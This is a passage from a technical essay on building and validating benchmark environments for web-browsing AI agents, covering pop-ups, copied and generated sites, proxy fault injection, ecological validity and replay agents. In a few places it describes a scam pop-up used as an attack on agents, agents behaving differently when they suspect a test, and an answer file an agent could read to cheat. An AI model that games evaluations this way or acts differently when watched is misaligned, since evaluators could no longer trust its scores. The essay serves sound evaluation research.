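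*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent's actions conflict with its instructions, its earlier actions or the current screen. One of its six settings is pop-up distractions, which include advertisements, surveys and notifications related to the site's subject. Each test case preserves the instructions, the action history and the current observation just before a likely mistake, and the model chooses only the next action. This makes it easy to repeat a single decision many times, for instance with and without a close button. Like the single screenshots that Ma and colleagues used, these test cases can't show whether the agent would recover from a mistake.

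Recorded advertisements go out of date faster than the pages around them. An agent may ignore a Black Friday offer because the date has passed, and so seem harder to distract than it is. Many of the political advertisements Zeng and colleagues collected concern an election that is long over. Setting the browser's clock to the recording date makes the page and the advertisement agree, although the model may still know about later events.

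The alternative is to collect new advertisements every few months, but then scores from different editions aren't directly comparable. The evaluator should run at least one unchanged agent on both the old and new sets. If its score drops by five points, a similar drop for another agent may be due to the new advertisements.

The code in a recorded advertisement can also keep running. If it contacts the advertising network, the slot may fill with a new advertisement or stay empty. Dimova and colleagues had a similar problem with archived pages, where consent banners often failed to load. It is safer to save the advertisement after the browser has drawn it and to block all outside requests during the test.

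### Copies of real sites

A copy of a website runs on software that the evaluator controls instead of the company's server, so the agent can search, book and buy without affecting anyone. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, provides copies of 11 popular sites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail, with fixed prices, messages and dates. The browser stores any changes the agent makes, such as a new booking, and opening the address "/clear" deletes them.

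The configuration settings can add delays and errors, or hide the labels that screen readers use. Hiding the labels is useful for studying distraction because it changes the accessibility tree but not the screenshot. However, the copies start with the user logged in and have no CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from robots), so agents never encounter these common interruptions.

WebHarbor is much larger, with 153 sites and 3,518 tasks. Coding agents wrote the sites over about five months, and 57 contributors guided and checked the work. Copying all of a site like Amazon wasn't feasible, so they rebuilt only what the tasks required and added surrounding content, such as similar products that aren't the right answer. But a copy could support every task and still lack the original site's newsletter prompt. An evaluator should compare a copy with a crawl of the original before treating it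 as typical.

Human checking seems worthwhile. In a pilot study of 26 WebHarbor sites, 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as unresponsive buttons. An unresponsive "Close" button would turn an ordinary prompt into one that no agent could dismiss.

WebAnything, from October 2026, automates the whole process and has produced 244 sites. One program explores the original site and rebuilds it, and another checks the result in a separate session. For the 84 sites with cost records, model calls cost an average of $2.63 per site, excluding some calls and other overheads. In the historical records that Xie and colleagues analysed, the building program passed its own work in 219 of 229 reports, but the separate checker found discrepancies in 39. Whoever adds distractors to a site should likewise have another person or program test them.

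A copy can look right without working properly. On five sites that both WebAnything and WebHarbor had rebuilt, three annotators judged WebAnything's version closer to the original in 12 of 14 page states and called the other two ties. But WebHarbor's versions passed 76.7% of the interaction tests, compared with 63.3% for WebAnything's. These percentages correspond to 23 and 19 out of 30, so the difference may be only four tests. Both qualities matter for distractors, because an on-screen prompt has to close like the original for every agent and also has to look like it for agents that see only screenshots.

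### Generated sites

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, generate the website and the task together. The process has four stages:

1. **Plan.** One language model drafts a task and a site with a high degree of randomness. Another revises at least 30% to 50% of the draft and checks that the task is logical and has the intended difficulty. In the published example, a user wants to book a wedding venue on a Saturday in May when prices are low and the white roses are in bloom.
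2. **Generate.** A coding agent studies real websites for their design and content, then writes the new one. The wedding site had eight pages and ten images, including a price calendar and a chart of flowering times.
3. **Refine.** Another agent repairs faults and adds distractors. It gave the wedding site ten more pages, so that every menu link led somewhere, and added a consent banner and a pop-up offering a private tour with a 10% discount. Its rules also allow for simulated network delays.
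4. **Validate.** An agent follows the planned solution in a real browser, with a limit of 50 steps. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 (74.1%) passed.

Every new visitor to the wedding site gets the consent banner one second after the page loads. The pop-up follows after a random delay, drawn uniformly from 5 to 15 seconds, if the visitor is still on the page. The browser stores the visitor's response to each, so neither comes back. Yuan and colleagues don't base these timings on measurements of real sites, and they don't report how many of the 934 tasks contain each distractor.

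This makes the pop-up's frequency depend on the agent's speed. If an agent spends t seconds on a page, with t between 5 and 15, the chance that the pop-up appears there is

P = (t − 5)/10

An agent that stays on a page for 15 seconds always gets the pop-up, while one that leaves after 7 seconds gets it 20% of the time. If the countdown restarts on every page, the faster agent has a 67% chance of meeting the pop-up within five pages (1 − 0.8⁵). A slower agent would therefore face a harder test. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since real sites may have the same effect. But an evaluator who wants the same conditions for every agent should tie the pop-up to an event in the task.

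The delay also changes from run to run, because the script draws a new random number each time. To make runs repeatable, the evaluator can draw all the delays in advance and save them with the tasks.

The published results don't show how much the distractors lowered scores, because all 14 model configurations ran only on the finished sites, not on matching versions without banners or pop-ups. The best configuration, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.9%, and it might have scored almost the same without the distractors.

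The evidence that results transfer to real sites is weak too. Yuan and colleagues point out that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Claude 4.5 Sonnet on their benchmark, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-5.2. A separate benchmark of 100 difficult browser tasks produced the same order, but with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5.2. Two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and only two of these models were the same. Even a perfect match would be about general ability, and models could still differ greatly in how they react to pop-ups. Yuan and colleagues say that a formal comparison between benchmarks was beyond the scope of their work.

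### Changing the traffic between browser and site

An evaluator can also change a site's responses on their way to the browser, without changing the site itself. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) places a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the site and the browser. The proxy decrypts each response, changes it if a rule applies, and encrypts it again. This works with any benchmark that runs over a network, without changes to the benchmark's code or the agent's.

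The rules set the type and frequency of each change. A rule can apply to one address or a group of addresses. It can also apply the k-th time a page loads, every k-th time, or at random a set number of times. An evaluator could write a rule that inserts a script to open a newsletter prompt on the third page. But some sites show new content without loading a new page, so the agent might pass through five screens while the proxy counts one page load.

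The main experiments test faults on three agents, all running on GPT-4o. Because that model is old, the success rates matter less than the pattern. On WebVoyager, which uses live sites, network errors reduced success from 42% to 2%, while server errors reduced it only to 30%. Kara and colleagues explain that this agent's software goes to Google when a page fails, so the agent could often continue from there after a server error. The surrounding software can affect robustness as much as the model does.

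The agent's browser-control software also affected the results. Script delays of more than 5 seconds hurt agents that used Playwright, while the agent that used Selenium coped with delays of up to 30 seconds. Evaluators who add delays should therefore test agents with the software that users will have.

Kara and colleagues also ran the proxy without injecting any faults. Success rates stayed about the same as without the proxy, and tasks took roughly 10% longer. Every injection tool needs this check because the tool itself could cause part of the performance loss.

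The pop-up in their experiments promised free bitcoin and led to a fake site, so it was an attack rather than an ordinary distractor. They mention that agents typically handled harmless pop-ups with a close button correctly, but give no figures.

### One newsletter prompt from start to finish

Suppose a crawl recorded a newsletter prompt on the museum's site. The prompt opened eight seconds after the visitor scrolled halfway down, in a 600-by-400-pixel box with an email field, a "Subscribe" button and a small × to close it.

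In the test, too, the prompt should appear only when the agent scrolls. An agent that reads the whole page as text may find the opening hours without scrolling and never see the prompt. That is a real advantage, and an estimate of performance in use should include it. A stress test needs the prompt in every run, so the evaluator should trigger it with an action every agent takes, such as opening the page that lists the opening hours.

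After the eight-second delay, a person may have found the answer, while a slow agent may still be processing its last screenshot. If the prompt opens before the agent clicks, the page has changed and the click may land on "Subscribe". This could happen in real use, so the evaluator shouldn't prevent it. But the log should include the times of the screenshot, the prompt and the click, so the evaluator can tell accidental clicks from deliberate ones.

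The share of the screen that the box covers depends on the window size. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave their screenshot-only agents the window sizes that the model providers recommend, which were 1,600 by 900 pixels for GPT models and 1,024 by 768 for Claude models. The museum's prompt would cover 17% of the larger window and 31% of the smaller one. The evaluator can give all agents the same window, or accept the difference as part of how each agent works, but should report the choice.

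Some prompts take keyboard focus when they open. If the agent then types "Sunday", intending it for the museum's search box, the word goes into the prompt's email field instead. A copy of the prompt that doesn't take focus would make the task easier than it is on the real site.

The copied prompt's close button should have the same size and the same name in the code as the original, even if that name is unhelpful. If the original button has no name, the copy should have none either. If pressing Escape or clicking outside the box closed the real prompt, it should close the copy too. The test site should remember that the agent closed the prompt for as long as the real site would. The evaluator deletes this record before the next run, unless the test is about returning visitors.

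The safest way to show the prompt is to have the browser render it as part of the page, so that the screenshot, the DOM and the accessibility tree all come from the same element. The prompt should be in the same place in the DOM as the original, including any frame or shadow DOM around it. In the accessibility tree, it should have the same role, such as "dialog", and the same button names.

When an evaluator edits the agent's text observation directly, appending the prompt to the end of the tree is easy to program, but an agent could learn that the last item is always the distractor. If the agent's software shortens long pages, it might also cut the prompt off. The links behind the prompt may remain in the list as if the agent could still click on them.

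### Giveaways and dead ends

Careless injection can make a distractor too easy to recognise. Yin and colleagues told the text-reading agents in their tests that dialogs labelled "OVERLAY" block the page and should be handled first. If the agent's software adds that label in normal use, the label is part of the agent. Otherwise, the test gives the agent help that it wouldn't get on a real site.

File names and code can also reveal that an environment is a test. The data file of WebForge's wedding site stores the correct answers under the name "ground_truth" and false booking codes under "deceptive_codes". The values are in Base64, a standard text encoding that anyone can reverse without a key, although Yuan and colleagues describe them as encrypted. An agent that opened this file could discover that it was in a test and read the answer. Prompts that all share one template are another giveaway,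 because a developer could write a rule that closes only prompts with that template.

Yin and colleagues build the code for page changes into every site and keep it inactive in the clean run, so the agent can't recognise a disturbed site just from the code's presence.

Injection can also make a task impossible. WebForge's coding agent used the browser's built-in alert boxes to report missing form entries. Many automation tools can't close these boxes, so the run would have got stuck, and the refining agent replaced them with messages on the page. This makes sense for a benchmark in which every task is meant to be solvable. But some real sites use alert boxes, and an agent that can't close them will fail there, so an estimate of real-world performance should include those failures.

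Other dead ends are plain mistakes, such as a close button below the edge of a small window or a prompt that reopens after every click. Replaying a known solution should catch most of them. WebForge's validation agent encountered the tour pop-up at its second step, closed it and finished the booking in 24 steps. One replay tests only one delay and one window size, so the evaluator should repeat the replay with the shortest and longest delays and every window size in the test.

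### Varying strength, combinations and seeds

Yin and colleagues (September 2026) offer the most careful example of controlled changes to a website. They took 519 tasks across seven self-hosted sites and ran each task twice, once on the normal site and once with a change. Each change had to be repeatable, visible to the agent, possible to work around, realistic and mainly a test of one ability. The changes lowered the success rates of six text-reading agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's first-attempt success rate fell by 10.0 points.

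Most of the 963 injected changes are lookalike entries, false success messages and outdated data. Only 13 are interrupting dialogs or overlays that intercept clicks, so these losses aren't estimates for pop-ups or banners. The additional experiments are more useful as a model for testing distractors.

One experiment varied how many times the site reported success without saving the agent's work before a request went through, from zero to three. For all three agents tested, the success rate fell with each increase. Adding more lookalike entries had a less regular effect because the extra entries also changed the layout and order of the list. Advertisements in the text would cause the same problem, since each one pushes the opening hours further down. The size of a close button is easier to vary without disturbing the rest of the page.

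Another experiment crossed two changes, so that agents met neither, each one alone, and both. If s is the success rate in each condition, the interaction is

I = s_both − s_A − s_B + s_neither

A negative value means that the combination does extra damage, as in the earlier invented example of a consent banner and a newsletter prompt, where I is −26 points. Yin and colleagues crossed lookalike entries with false success messages on 60 tasks, using three agents. They measured an interaction of 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 14.4. The study was large enough to detect an interaction of 26 points, but not one of five. Even a test of two distractors therefore needs several hundred runs to show whether their losses are additive.

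The last experiment changed the seed, a number that determines the random parts of a site, such as its products and messages. Across 56 tasks, success fell for both agents with all three seeds, and the confidence interval for the change excluded zero in five of the six combinations.

Repeating a run with the same seed measures how much the agent itself varies. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each attempted the same 140 task pairs three times, the average losses were 27.1 and 27.6 points, with variations of only 1.4 and 2.5 points. An evaluator should repeat runs both with the same seed and with new seeds, and let each new seed pick a different recorded newsletter prompt. Otherwise a result that holds only for one prompt's wording and design could be mistaken for a result about newsletter prompts in general.

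## Testing whether the environment stands for the real web

Agents may behave differently in a test than on the websites it copies, even if the evaluator measures the distractors carefully and places them correctly. If they do, the test has low ecological validity, which is the degree to which a test's results hold in the setting they are supposed to describe.

### Sampling situations as well as subjects

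Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, argued that psychologists should sample the situations in an experiment as carefully as they sample people. In one of the book's examples, 25 people judged photographs of 46 others. Adding judges would show whether other people respond to these photographs in the same way, which Brunswik called populational generality, but showing whether the results hold for other faces, which he called ecological generality, would require more photographs. Similarly, running ten agents on one newsletter prompt can't show how any of them would handle a different prompt.

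Brunswik called the alternative representative design. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes an early attempt. An experimenter followed a student around for four weeks and, at random moments, asked the student to estimate the size of whatever they were looking at, which produced judgements in 180 ordinary situations. Deciding which situations count is the hard part, and Brunswik conceded that this study never defined them precisely. Brunswik also criticised experiments that combine every level of one variable with every level of another equally often, because they can create combinations that don't exist outside the laboratory.

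Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) explain in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* that Brunswik originally used "ecological validity" for the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. Later researchers confused it with representative design, and many now use it to praise or dismiss experiments without defining the "real world" they have in mind. Holleman and colleagues cite studies of how much people look at each other while baking a cake, sharing a meal or sitting in a waiting room. They recommend that researchers name the situation they are studying instead of treating all of these as "real-world" interaction. "Realistic web tasks" is just as vague, whereas an evaluator can sample and check "first visits to European online shops, in a desktop browser without an ad blocker".

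An evaluator should compare what cues mean in the test environment and on the real web, as well as how often pop-up boxes appear in each. For example, a cross in the corner of a box is a cue that the visitor can close it without losing anything important. If every box in a test is a distractor, the cue is always right, and an agent that closes every box will do well. But suppose that one box in ten on real shopping sites asks which branch's stock the visitor wants to see, and the task depends on the answer. Closing every box would then cause trouble with a tenth of them.

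Looking real and predicting real-world behaviour are separate properties. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of tests for people with schizophrenia, uses "verisimilitude" for the resemblance between a test's demands and those of everyday life. Experts can judge this resemblance, but it takes data to establish whether test scores predict what patients do at home. For agent environments, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that methods for checking correctness are well established but fidelity is under-researched.

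### Comparing statistics with held-out pages

The easiest check is to compare the test's distractors with those on real pages that the evaluator did not use to build the test. The evaluator should set aside whole sites rather than individual pages. Otherwise the museum's consent banner could end up in both groups, and the groups would match only because they share a site.

If p_k is the share of tasks with distractor type k on the held-out sites and r_k is its share in the test, the total variation distance between the two is

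D = ½ (|p_1 − r_1| + … + |p_K − r_K|)

Suppose the held-out sites have no overlay in 50% of tasks, a consent banner in 35%, a newsletter prompt in 14% and a full-page advertisement in 1%. The shares in the test are 45%, 40%, 13% and 2%, so D is 6%. If each type is equally hard in both settings, expected success can't differ by more than D times the gap between the agent's best and worst success rates across the types. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time without overlays and 20% with full-page advertisements, the limit is 3.6 percentage points. Two random halves of the real sites will also differ a little, so the evaluator should calculate D between them for comparison.

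The weak point is the assumption that each type of distractor is equally hard on the live sites and the copies, because matching frequencies can't confirm it. Suppose newsletter prompts appear in 20% of tasks in both settings, with the same sizes and delays. In each setting, an agent that reads the accessibility tree attempts 200 tasks that include a prompt.

| Outcome | Copies | Live sites |
|---|---|---|
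| Completed the task | 150 | 150 |
| Signed the user up by mistake | 40 | 0 |
| Ran out of steps with the prompt still open | 10 | 50 |

On the copies, the email field already contains the user's address, so one click on "Subscribe" signs the user up. On the live sites, the field is empty and the same click does nothing. The cross is named "Close" in the copies' code but has no name on the live sites. The distractor statistics and success rates match, but the failures are completely different. A developer who taught the agent to look for a button named "Close" could gain up to 25 points on these tasks in the test and nothing on the live sites.

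Comparing the button names and the field's contents would have revealed the problem. But there are many details like these, and an evaluator will compare only the ones that seem important beforehand.

### Telling real pages from synthetic ones

Another check doesn't require a list of details. The evaluator mixes equal numbers of real and synthetic pages and asks people, or a classifier (a program trained to sort examples into categories), to tell them apart. Someone who guesses will be right about 50% of the time. If A is the accuracy on new pages, then

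D ≥ 2A − 1

where D is now the distance between the two collections of whole pages. An accuracy of 60% therefore means that D is at least 20%, apart from sampling error. The reverse doesn't hold, since a poor classifier may score 50% on pages that differ in obvious ways.

A classifier can distinguish copied pages from real ones with high accuracy by using differences that don't affect the agent. If it has access to the full code, it might identify every copy by its missing tracking scripts, which an agent that sees only screenshots would never encounter. The classifier should therefore receive only what the agent receives. Even then, it may find a difference, such as the style of the photographs, that has no effect on what the agent does.

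Low accuracy can be falsely reassuring, especially when people judge still images. Nobody can tell from a screenshot whether a close button works or what name it has in the code. Most participants in the study by Guo and colleagues took the inserted designs for part of the website, but an agent reading the page's elements might not have. The judges should also see several pages from each site, because a prompt that looks authentic on its own may look artificial when twenty share its layout.

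Agents may recognise a page as synthetic. This would distort the results if an agent took more care because it suspected a test, or clicked more freely because it assumed that no real money was involved. The web address is one possible clue. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small models that work from screenshots but also receive the current address at every step. If a copy of a shop runs at an address beginning with "localhost", which refers to the user's own machine, such a model has a hint throughout the task that the shop is not real.

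To test whether an agent acts differently when a site looks like a copy, an evaluator can change one clue and leave everything else the same. For example, the evaluator could use a proxy to serve the same copy of a shop to the same agent under the shop's normal address and under a local one, then compare the clicks on distractors. If the results match, the address probably doesn't matter much, though other clues might. This is more informative than asking the agent whether the site is real, because the question may raise a suspicion the agent didn't have. It is also more informative than relying on the agent's written reasoning, because the agent may suspect a test without mentioning it.

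### Running the same agents on both

The most direct check is to give the same agents the same tasks on live sites and on copies, at about the same time. The evaluator can then compare success rates, types of failure and the agents' rankings.

Results on the copies and the live sites will sometimes differ even if the copies are perfect. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task will, on average, get different results on 32% of tasks in two independent rounds (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The live runs therefore need to be repeated at least once to measure how often they disagree with each other. If the copies disagree with the live sites no more often than that, the difference may just be chance.

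For a benchmark about distraction, the loss caused by distractors matters more than the success rate itself. A copy might be easier overall because it loads faster, but its pop-ups might do the same damage as real ones. With runs in four conditions, the gap between the two losses is

G = (live, clean − live, distracted) − (copy, clean − copy, distracted)

Each term is a success rate. If each rate is about 75% and comes from 200 independent runs, G has a standard error of 6.1 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 15 points but not one of five. Running the same tasks in all four conditions should reduce this error, because some of the variation in task difficulty cancels out.

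This check can mislead too, because not every task is safe to try on a live site. When Awadallah and colleagues collected training data on live sites, they did not allow their agent to create accounts, complete purchases or send messages. A matched test with similar rules could show that an agent makes the same search mistakes on copies as on live sites, but it would leave out the unwanted purchases and subscriptions that users care about most. It would also leave out sites that block agents.

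Matching rankings are weak evidence that an environment stands for the real web when only a few agents are compared, as in WebForge's three-model comparison. Adding agents helps only if some are close in general ability but react differently to distractors. Otherwise, almost any reasonable set of tasks would rank the strong agents above the weak ones.

### Training on copies and testing on live sites

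Awadallah and colleagues (June 2026) provide some evidence that copies of websites can resemble the originals in useful ways. They built working replicas of four websites and had an agent based on GPT-5.4 complete tasks on them. They trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on recordings of the agent's work and tested it on the live sites. The control was the same model trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites.

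| Live site | Control | With replica training |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The model improved on all four sites, which would be unlikely if the replicas had little in common with the real sites. But the percentages are consistent with one run on about 40 tasks per site, so the ten-point gain may be only about 15 tasks. The improved model had also trained on more data than the control. A second control, trained on the same amount of extra data from replicas of other sites, would show how much of the gain came from copying these four.

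Even a larger gain would be only indirect evidence that the replicas are suitable for evaluation. Training on a replica of GitHub can teach a model where to find the search filters even if agents succeed at a different rate on the live site. The replica could have the right menus but no advertisements. Awadallah and colleagues list advertisements, delays, layout and changing content among the remaining differences between the replicas and the live sites. An evaluator who ran agents on these replicas might learn very little about how the agents deal with distractors, even while learning a lot about how they use GitHub.

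A direct test would use the replicas to predict the live scores of several agents that had not trained on those replicas. The evaluator would record the predictions before the live runs, including how much consent banners and advertisements should lower each agent's score.

### When agents change places

A test on live websites may still not represent ordinary use. Online-Mind2Web, a 2025 benchmark by Xue, Qi and colleagues, has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. Agents did much worse on it than their developers had reported for WebVoyager. Many recent agents, with the exception of OpenAI's Operator, did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The lower scores probably came from differences in the tasks, the scoring and the developers' own testing methods. A move from simulated to live sites can't explain them, because WebVoyager also uses live sites.

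Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the two benchmarks still give different pictures. Awadallah and colleagues report these scores:

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Their GPT-5.4 agent | 93.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 with labelled screenshots | 90.6% | 57.7% |
| Fara1.5-27B | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% |

The GPT-5 agent beats both Fara models on WebVoyager but loses to both on Online-Mind2Web. Different language models judged the two benchmarks, which may explain part of the change. Still, saying that an agent was "tested on live sites" evidently isn't enough to explain what its score represents. Holleman and colleagues make a similar argument about calling experiments "real-world".

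*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; published at ICLR) let users choose the tasks. Each user set up a Windows or Ubuntu desktop, wrote a request and watched recordings of two anonymous agents attempting it on identical virtual machines. The user then chose the better agent and marked whether each had completed the task correctly. After filtering, 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents remained.

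The team converted the votes into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. The chance that users prefer agent A to agent B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_A − E_B)/400))

where E is an agent's score. Wang and colleagues report "striking ranking reversals" compared with existing benchmarks. The table shows the five agents in their comparison with OSWorld, ranked among themselves.

| Agent | Place on OSWorld | Place in the Arena | Arena score | Judged correct |
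|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 1,167 | 52.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 2 | 3 | 1,092 | 49.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 2 | 1,140 | 52.3% |
| Operator | 4 | 4 | 1,064 | 37.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 1,023 | 35.8% |

On these figures, only one of the ten pairs changed order. A chart in the paper contradicts the leaderboard by putting Operator ahead of UI-TARS-1.5 in the Arena; if the chart is right, two pairs changed order. Users would be expected to prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet to UI-TARS-1.5 about 57% of the time, but their 2.4-point difference in correct tasks is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points. "Striking" seems too strong a word for the results from these five agents.

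The change is clearer for CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click. It scored 60.1% on a revised version of OSWorld, a leading result, but came fifth in the Arena, where users judged 41.8% of its attempts correct. The Arena result is based on only 110 votes. The recordings also showed only the screen, so users could not see errors in CoAct-1's code or tool calls and may also have missed useful work.

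Several other things changed along with the tasks. Users voted on how an agent worked as well as on the result, and agents could ask them questions. Win rates were highest for agents that asked one or two questions. Users also wrote their own tasks, so different pairs of agents faced different requests. The power analysis assumes more than 200 votes per pair, but the 2,201 votes average about 33 for each of the 66 pairs. The ranking model helps by also using indirect comparisons, but small gaps between agents remain uncertain.

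In a separate analysis, Wang and colleagues divided 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't, then ranked the agents on each group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first on both, while UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the OSWorld-like tasks than on the others. Both groups used the same platform and voting system, so this is better evidence that the choice of tasks affects rankings. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of advertisements or consent banners, but they suggest that a benchmark with a perfect mix of distractors could still rank agents wrongly if its tasks differ from users' tasks.

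### Repeated runs and replayed runs

An environment can match every recorded page and still fail to test whether an agent looks at the screen. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* with a replay agent, a script of about one megabyte. For each task that a leading model had completed, they recorded a successful run, and the script repeated that run's clicks and keystrokes without observing the screen.

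On OSWorld, the script scored 71.1%, compared with 70.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced the recordings. On 96 tasks from the phone benchmark MobileWorld, it scored 41.5%, compared with 32.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. The script can outscore the model that produced its recordings because it needs only one successful recording, while the model has to succeed on every run. In an environment that responds identically every time, a script built from three attempts per task has an expected score equal to the model's Pass@3, the measure RealGUINoise uses, even though the script never processes the noise.

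Fixed distractors have the same weakness. If the museum's newsletter prompt always opens at the same point in the task, a recorded click will close it. An agent trained on the benchmark could learn that click without learning to recognise prompts. An evaluator can check for this by replaying successful runs with newly drawn prompts, positions and delays. If the replayed runs still do well, the changes don't require agents to look at the page.

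D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld to make replaying difficult. It has 15 phone applications and varies the stored data, visual theme, starting screen and details of each task. The replay agent scored 6.9% on it, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7%. But this variety doesn't make DigiWorld representative, because it combines features without weighting the combinations by how often users meet them. That approach is close to the designs Brunswik criticised. To resist replay and still estimate ordinary use, an environment should draw its variations from the measured distribution.

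Variation in the environment also makes scores less certain. Changing a single feature of DigiWorld, such as the theme, shifted success rates by an average of 9 to 21 percentage points, depending on the feature and the model. Repeated runs on an unchanged page don't measure these shifts.

D'Oro and colleagues simulated how the reliability of confidence intervals depends on which sources of variation they include. According to AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a summary of a talk by D'Oro, the simulation used 15 applications with eight scenarios each, 27 versions of every scenario and three runs per version. Intervals that accounted only for differences between runs were meant to contain the true score 95% of the time, but did so 17% of the time. Including differences between versions raised this to 56%, and adding differences between scenarios raised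 it to 95%. A comparison of live sites with copies also needs to account for such differences, or it could mistake the effect of an unlucky choice of sites for a fault in the copies.

The usual formula for a confidence interval also fails when there are only a few runs per task. If an agent succeeds three times out of three, the formula gives 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which D'Oro and colleagues recommend, spans 44% to 100%. Three successes out of three on a copy and two out of three on the live site are therefore almost no evidence of a difference.

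### How long a measurement lasts

A comparison with live sites is valid only for the time when the evaluator made it. Awadallah and colleagues introduced WebTailBench in 2025 and have already updated 270 of its tasks, partly because dates had passed and partly because some wording was ambiguous. Distractors also change, at different speeds. In a crawl by Zeng and colleagues during the 2020 US election season, the number of political advertisements rose and fell sharply within months. Consent banners depend more on law and can spread quickly when it changes. Among popular German sites, the measured share with pay-or-accept walls nearly doubled between two studies a year apart.

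Not every change requires a new benchmark. If distractor type k becomes more common by Δp_k, and tasks without distractors become rarer by the same amount, expected success changes by

ΔS = Δp_k (s_k − s_0)

where s_0 is the success rate without distractors. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time without overlays and 60% with a newsletter prompt, a rise in prompts from 14% to 20% of tasks lowers expected success by 1.2 points. A rise in full-page advertisements from 1% to 3% has the same effect if the agent's success rate with them is 20%. An evaluator should therefore watch rare but harmful distractors closely.

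Revisiting the same sites is an efficient way to detect change. Suppose 70 of 500 sites had a newsletter prompt last year. This year 40 more have added one and 10 have removed theirs, so the share has risen from 14% to 20%. The standard error of this six-point increase is 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for two separate samples of 500 sites. But a fixed group of sites gradually goes out of date because it never includes new ones. The evaluator should replace some of the sites each time, and repeat the survey early if a privacy law, a browser or a major advertising standard changes.

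New agents can also invalidate an earlier comparison between the copy and the live site, even if the web hasn't changed. A copy whose close buttons are misnamed in the code may work well for agents that only see screenshots. If the next version of an agent also reads the accessibility tree, its results on the copy could differ from those on the live site. The evaluator should repeat at least a small part of the matched test whenever an agent starts to receive different information from the page.
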